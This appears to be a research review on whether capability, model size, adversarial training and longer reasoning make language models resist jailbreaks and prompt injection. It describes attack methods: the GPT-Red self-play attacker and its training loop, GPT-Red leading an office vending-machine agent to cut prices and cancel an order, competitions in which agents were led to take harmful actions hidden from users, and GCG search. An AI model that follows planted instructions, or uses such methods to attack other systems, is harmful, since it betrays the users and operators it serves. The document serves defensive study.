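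Panfilov and colleagues use a target's MMLU-Pro score as a stand-in for its safety training, because developers rarely disclose how much they do. MMLU-Pro doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the substitution works well for most of their targets. After they set aside four models, the score accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest attack success rate against each target.

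The four exceptions were the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3. All had low or middling scores but resisted even much more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models resisted because they tend to refuse too much, and Llama 3 8B because it probably had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Vicuna 7B is far easier to jailbreak than Llama 2 7B, although their MMLU-Pro scores are nearly the same (22% and 21%).

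GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its generation, was considerably better at hacking tasks than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found the two models about equally resistant to jailbreaks spread over several turns. If general ability were the main source of resistance, Sol should have done better against the same attackers. OpenAI considers this evaluation provisional, so it could have missed a modest gain.

Davies, the head of AISI's red team, reports a much weaker correlation in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes resistance to developers' investment in safeguards instead. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks and attacks systems with all their safeguards, while Panfilov and colleagues mostly measured how models respond to four standard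 recipes. Greater ability may help a model recognize a standard trick without helping much against an expert who keeps looking for new ones.

The curve also depends on the recipe. TAP did best overall, and it kept working against targets that were further ahead of the attacker. PAP was the weakest overall but often did best on the better-defended targets. A new recipe can therefore raise an attacker's success without any change in its MMLU-Pro score.

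The capability gap is undefined for gradient-based attacks such as GCG, because the algorithm has no multiple-choice test score to compare with the target's. GCG works by lowering a loss, not by persuading or deceiving the target, so the target's skill at spotting a suspicious story gives it no obvious protection. The gap therefore can't explain why GCG succeeds less often on some larger models. The attacker's ability matters only indirectly, through the designer of the search, which may now be an AI agent.

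### An attacker trained by self-play

Panfilov and colleagues noted that their framework might fail if training could turn a weak model into a strong attacker. OpenAI has since trained an attacker on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5 and used self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and its defenders train against each other. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. One round of training works as follows:

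1. The training program selects a task, a defender, a harmful goal such as leaking an access key, and a place for the attack, such as an email that the defender will read.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, examines the result and revises it.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it changes anything that a real attacker could not.
4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place.
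5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task. The program then updates the weights of both.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, so that the attacker, GPT-Red, had to look for each one's weaknesses. Training took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

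GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5. An accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), compares it with human attackers on scenarios from a public competition. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* reports that the competition had 464 participants. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers on 13%.

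Some of that lead comes from being able to test drafts on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test and revise. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

Comparing GPT-Red with ordinary GPT-5.5 is more useful for studying the capability gap, because both attackers began with the same weights. On ten data-theft tasks they did about equally well at first, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training had made GPT-Red better at attacking than its starting ability would suggest. A test whose attacker is a model that hasn't been trained to attack can therefore overstate robustness, even if that model is as capable as the target.

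GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new models resisted prompt injection much better than their predecessors, and OpenAI found no loss of general capability and no sign that the models had begun refusing legitimate requests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives separate figures for Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the family.

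| Attack | Success on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the user's own message | 0.05% (Sol) |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, placed in material the agent reads | 3.77% (Sol), 3.32% (Terra), 2.94% (Luna) |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | from 11% to just under 50% |
| Fake reasoning, which imitates the target's own chain of thought | 4.1%, down from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 |
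| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |

The results vary so much partly because of how Wallace and colleagues chose the attacks. They ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each one worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Almost half of the attacks in the hardest of these tests still succeeded, far more than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.

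Sol, the flagship, did slightly worse than Terra and Luna on indirect injections. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, but if the more expensive models are larger, size did not visibly help against this attacker. But the differences are under one percentage point, and all three models belong to a family trained to resist prompt injection.

### What resisting a training partner shows

GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist instructions from untrusted sources in general, or it may have learned only to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. The second could be the case, because R2D2 learned to resist GCG but not a differently structured prompt.

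There is some evidence that GPT-5.6 learned something more general. OpenAI left agentic coding out of the model's robustness training, but resistance improved there too. In smaller self-play experiments, later versions of the attacker did better against almost every version of the defender, which suggests the attacker was gaining skill and not just cycling through tricks. Defenders trained through self-play also did better on separate tests than those trained against an attacker that never changed.

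The 0% for human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was static and used attacks that people wrote in 2025 for earlier models.

GPT-Red's results on GPT-5.6 come from a partly adaptive test. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but it had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 was then trained using GPT-Red, so the defender had the last round of training. A fairer test would train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and then measure again.

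The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* had this kind of practice on GPT-5.6 Terra, and its success rate within ten attempts rose from 6.1% to 45.0%. The 45.0% isn't directly comparable with GPT-Red's 3.32%, which is an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent and every case equally hard, 3.32% per attempt would become 29% over ten. The gap between 29% and 45.0% is fairly modest, and the two studies used different cases. The rise from 6.1% is a better reason than this gap to expect that GPT-Red would also improve with practice on GPT-5.6.

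GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks no better than GPT-5.5 did. So the gain from training did not extend to every kind of attack. Sol's greater capability alone does not explain the gain either, because it should have improved jailbreak resistance as well.

### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after further training of the same kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results against GPT-Red and from an outside test by Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held earlier in 2026.

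| Test of indirect prompt injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

Astra did better than Sol on both tests, but the improvement looks about six times as large when the attacker is the one OpenAI trains against. Part of the difference arises because Gray Swan counts success over 15 attempts. If all the scenarios were equally hard, its figures would correspond to success rates of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra. That 3.5-fold reduction is still far smaller than the 18-fold reduction with OpenAI's attacker.

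Even the outside figure may overstate Astra's robustness. The attacks came from a fixed collection that predates the model, so nobody had adapted them to it. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the reduction. The test does show that a benefit remains against attacks that didn't come from GPT-Red, which testing against GPT-Red alone could not show.

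Sol's results suggest that human attackers have kept improving. Sol resisted every attack from the 2025 competition, but at least one of 15 attacks succeeded in 27.0% of Gray Swan's 2026 scenarios. The extra attempts and different scenarios could explain much of this difference.

Astra's resistance to jailbreaks improved too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. Comparisons like this can favour the newer model. For example, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests used attacks designed to break earlier models, and OpenAI warns that those models score lower for that reason. But half of the prompts in those tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against other new attackers that could adapt during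 a conversation.

Jailbreak resistance stayed flat from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and rose sharply with Astra, although capability increased both times. That pattern fits a change in safety training better than a steady benefit from capability.

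## Evidence that size brings real robustness

Even if Astra's gain came from new training, a larger size could make that training more effective. A larger model might need fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, and might also resist attacks that were not in its training. Some of the fall in attack success would then reflect real robustness, and a stronger search for attacks would not remove it.

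### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues tested this on their Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers. The Pythia models had all learned from the same text, and every size went through the same adversarial training, so the training recipe explains little of any difference between them. Each round worked as follows:

1. Run GCG on the current model and add 200 attacked examples to a pool.
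2. Draw 1,000 training examples from the pool and from the original clean data, favouring recent attacks and those that worked best.
3. Train the model on these examples, then start again with a slightly longer attack.

The attack grew from 8 steps to 64 during training. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved.

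Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more FLOPs in total. A developer who pays experts to write attacks would benefit from needing fewer of them, while the extra compute would matter more to one who generates attacks automatically.

Models of all sizes improved at about the same rate during adversarial training, so larger models kept any lead they started with but did not extend it. Still, when each model received adversarial training worth 0.001% of its pretraining compute, the larger models were harder to attack in both families. This comparison is fairer than one based on raw FLOPs, and it supports a real effect of size on the robustness of these classifiers.

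### Attacks left out of the training

A model that resists the attack used in its training may only have learned to spot a pattern, such as a string of odd tokens at the end of a prompt. GPT-5.6's results against GPT-Red raise the same doubt. Resistance to an attack that looks different, or is placed elsewhere, is better evidence that the model learned something broader.

Howe and colleagues ran five tests of this kind.

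| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | All sizes improved at similar rates |
| GCG | BEAST | All sizes improved, with no advantage from size |
| GCG | GCG string placed 90% of the way through the text | Larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG | GCG string placed at the front | No size resisted reliably |
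| RandomToken | GCG | Smaller models gained more |

Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models generally cope better with changes in the attack. Only the test with the attack string placed 90% of the way through the prompt clearly supports this. It shows that the larger models had learned more than to distrust the last few tokens. But their resistance did not extend to strings at the front of the prompt, where an attacker is just as free to put them. Howe and colleagues suspect that even larger models might resist those too, but they did not test any.

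The benefit of size also depended on the task. After training, even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, at 0.5B, resisted the moved string on spam detection, but not on the harder task of picking the less harmful conversation.

In the last test, training on random strings cut GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%. The larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suggest that small models learn from random strings because almost any odd text confuses them, while larger models already handle such text and need harder examples to improve.

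Published safety filters, which label prompts as safe or unsafe, don't show a benefit from size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% at 2B and 54.7% at 9B, and that Meta's LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% at 1B and 48.4% at 8B. The models in each series may also differ in training, a problem that Howe and colleagues' design mostly avoids. The same tests show that familiar benchmarks can greatly overstate a filter's accuracy. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy of ten filters, but scored 57 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public ones.

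Resistance can also carry over to new settings in deployed models, as it did to coding tasks after GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red, but that result isn't a comparison of models of different sizes.

### The balance between attack and defence

A developer can keep adding adversarial training, and an attacker can keep adding search. To see who gains when both do, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on one input against the compute the developer spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the points for each model fall roughly on a line, which corresponds to

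attack compute for 2% success = c × (training compute)^s

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling the training doubles the compute that the attacker needs. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the training multiplies it by only 1.4. If both sides double their compute, the attacker then has more than enough and succeeds more than 2% of the time.

The slope was below 1 at every size tested, so for any given model the attacker gains an advantage when both sides use more compute. The defender did even worse against attacks not used in training.

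However, the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so the attacker needed more compute against a larger model that had received the same amount of training. If that continues, a developer who increases model size and training together could make the attacker's compute grow by a larger factor than the training. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the developer does ten times as much training. On the same model, the attacker then needs 3.2 times as much compute. If the developer also moves to a larger model whose line is five times as high, the attacker needs about 16 times as much.

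Some of this shift would appear in FLOPs even if size did nothing for robustness. If a model ten times as large needed the same number of training rounds and attack steps, training and attack would each take ten times the compute. With a slope of 0.5, this alone would make the larger model's line 3.2 times as high. Howe and colleagues also measured both sides as a share of pretraining compute, which removes this effect for Pythia. Larger Pythia models needed fewer training rounds and more attack steps, so the extra compute per step can't explain the whole shift.

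A bigger doubt is that the shift might not hold under a better attack. The lines show what GCG needs, and the tests on Heads of Security showed how far a redesigned search can reduce that. A new method that helped equally at every model size would lower all the lines together and leave the shift in place, but one that helped most on large models could shrink or eliminate it. Nobody appears to have repeated these measurements with one of the newer methods.

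The two axes also measure different uses of compute. The developer uses compute for training once, while the attacker uses it again for each input, unless one attack string works on many inputs. Whether it is good news that attack takes more compute than defence therefore depends on how many attacks people make.

### Skilled people against many models

Human attackers who adapt to each model avoid several weaknesses of automated search. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 464-person competition whose attacks OpenAI later reused. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. The organisers gave the models random false names, so a model's reputation could not deter attackers.

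The three Claude models ranked in the order one would expect if size helped. Attacks succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Anthropic sells Opus as the most capable of the three and Haiku as the cheapest, but it doesn't publish their sizes. The organisers left Haiku's written reasoning on and turned it off for the other two. If reasoning protected Haiku, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

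Across all 13 models, the link was much weaker. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3). GPQA scores thus account for about 10% of the variation in attack success, the same share Davies reported for jailbreaks. With so few models, the data are compatible with anything from a strong protective effect (about −0.74) to a slightly harmful one (about 0.29), so they don't show that capability is irrelevant.

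Individual cases make training look more important. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier, although the names suggest that Lite is the smaller model. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

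Opus's low attack success rate probably didn't depend on who attacked it. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus. So Opus seems to resist most attacks that defeat the other models, and the few that beat it seem unusually strong. Qwen3 VL was among the easiest targets despite its 235 billion parameters, so a large model is not necessarily robust.

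These rates have weaknesses. A few skilled participants produced many of the successes, and participants could switch models at any time. Successes also continued at a roughly constant rate on every model, including Opus, so participants would have found more in a longer competition.

An earlier competition included two models with a larger gap in size. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break agents using 22 models, and broke all of them. The study describes GPT-4.5 as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, but not proportionally more robust. That wording leaves room for a modest gain, and both models are now old. Still, if size were the main cause of robustness, a tenfold increase within one company should have produced a visible difference. Attack success rates also differed substantially between o3-mini and o4-mini,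 which had similar capabilities.

### The same attacker on several Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to its target. In coding tasks, with reasoning and added safeguards turned off, Shade achieved 87.5% of its goals within 200 attempts against Sonnet 4.5, but only 17.5% against Opus 4.5, which is probably the larger model.

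The order reversed when the agents operated a computer through its screen. A single attack attempt succeeded 35.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 19.0% against Sonnet 4.5. With 200 attempts, the rates were 85.7% and 92.9%, so Opus was again slightly more robust. If size protected models in general, its effect should not depend so heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. Uneven safety training across settings could easily produce this pattern.

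Shade's success rate in coding then fell to zero against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts. Opus 4.6 is in the same product tier as Opus 4.5, so better training is a more likely cause than a big increase in size.

Newer models don't improve on every kind of attack at once. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights, Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but it gave undesirable answers to plain harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

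### Reasoning before the answer

A model can also use more compute when it answers, by writing longer reasoning. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of this compute for two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Each model's weights stayed the same, so neither size nor training could explain a change in how often attacks on it succeeded.

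Many of the tasks were artificial. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker might try to make it answer 42, or give the right answer plus one, so it was clear whether an attack had worked. On these tasks, and on web pages with planted instructions, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning, even though the model had no adversarial training for them.

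There were important exceptions:

- **Harmful requests.** An attacker model that reworded the requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame the judge for much of this, because the rewording often removed the harmful intent and the reply contained only general information.
- **Embedding attacks.** More reasoning helped on nearly all tasks, but an attacker who could add several unrestricted vectors soon succeeded almost every time.
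- **Shortened reasoning.** Some prompts persuaded the model to think less, which made it easier to attack. o1-preview resisted this much better than o1-mini.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, and the middle three levels differed little. Doubling the number of attempts is a useful gain, but a much smaller one than on the arithmetic tasks, where the attack success rate was near zero.

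Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7B to 32B parameters. They cut the reasoning off at a fixed limit, or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. As the limit rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%. The prompts told the models to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning gave them more chance to apply that rule. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

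The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted harmful or secret text in the reasoning itself as a failure. On one 14B model, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. This drop matters most when the attacker can read the reasoning and wants something in it, such as a password.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) later tested GPT-OSS-120B against attacks that scatter a harmful goal across a long text. The share of safe replies rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium, but only to 92% at high. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that extra effort did not help GPT-OSS models against attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

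Results on Claude models are just as mixed. The table gives attack success without added safeguards, from the Opus 4.6 system card.

| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's selected attacks, 100 attempts | Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 21.7% |
| Coding, 200 attempts | Opus 4.5 | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Coding, 200 attempts | Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Computer use, 1 attempt | Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.8% |
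| Computer use, 1 attempt | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% | 41.8% |

Anthropic could not explain the rise on Opus 4.6 because Gray Swan keeps those test cases private. Anthropic's other tests of that model showed no such rise. In the replayed competition attacks, reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%.

The results may be mixed because reasoning only helps if the model can still read its instructions correctly while under attack. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested this with altered images. At the highest level of reasoning, 39% of these attacks still succeeded against a version of o1 that accepts images, down from 46%.

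They then used the models' gradients to attack three image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training. They gave each model the image with and without an instruction to ignore any text in it. On the model with the most adversarial training, the attacker's loss after 300 steps was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it, so the instruction left the attack much further from succeeding. The instruction made almost no difference on the model with moderate adversarial training, and the attack succeeded despite it on the model with none.

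McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern with longer reasoning, which added little robustness to a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model until they trained its image-processing component to resist attacks. After that training, longer reasoning helped significantly. They also tested models with 72 and 90 billion parameters and concluded that size did not explain which models benefited.
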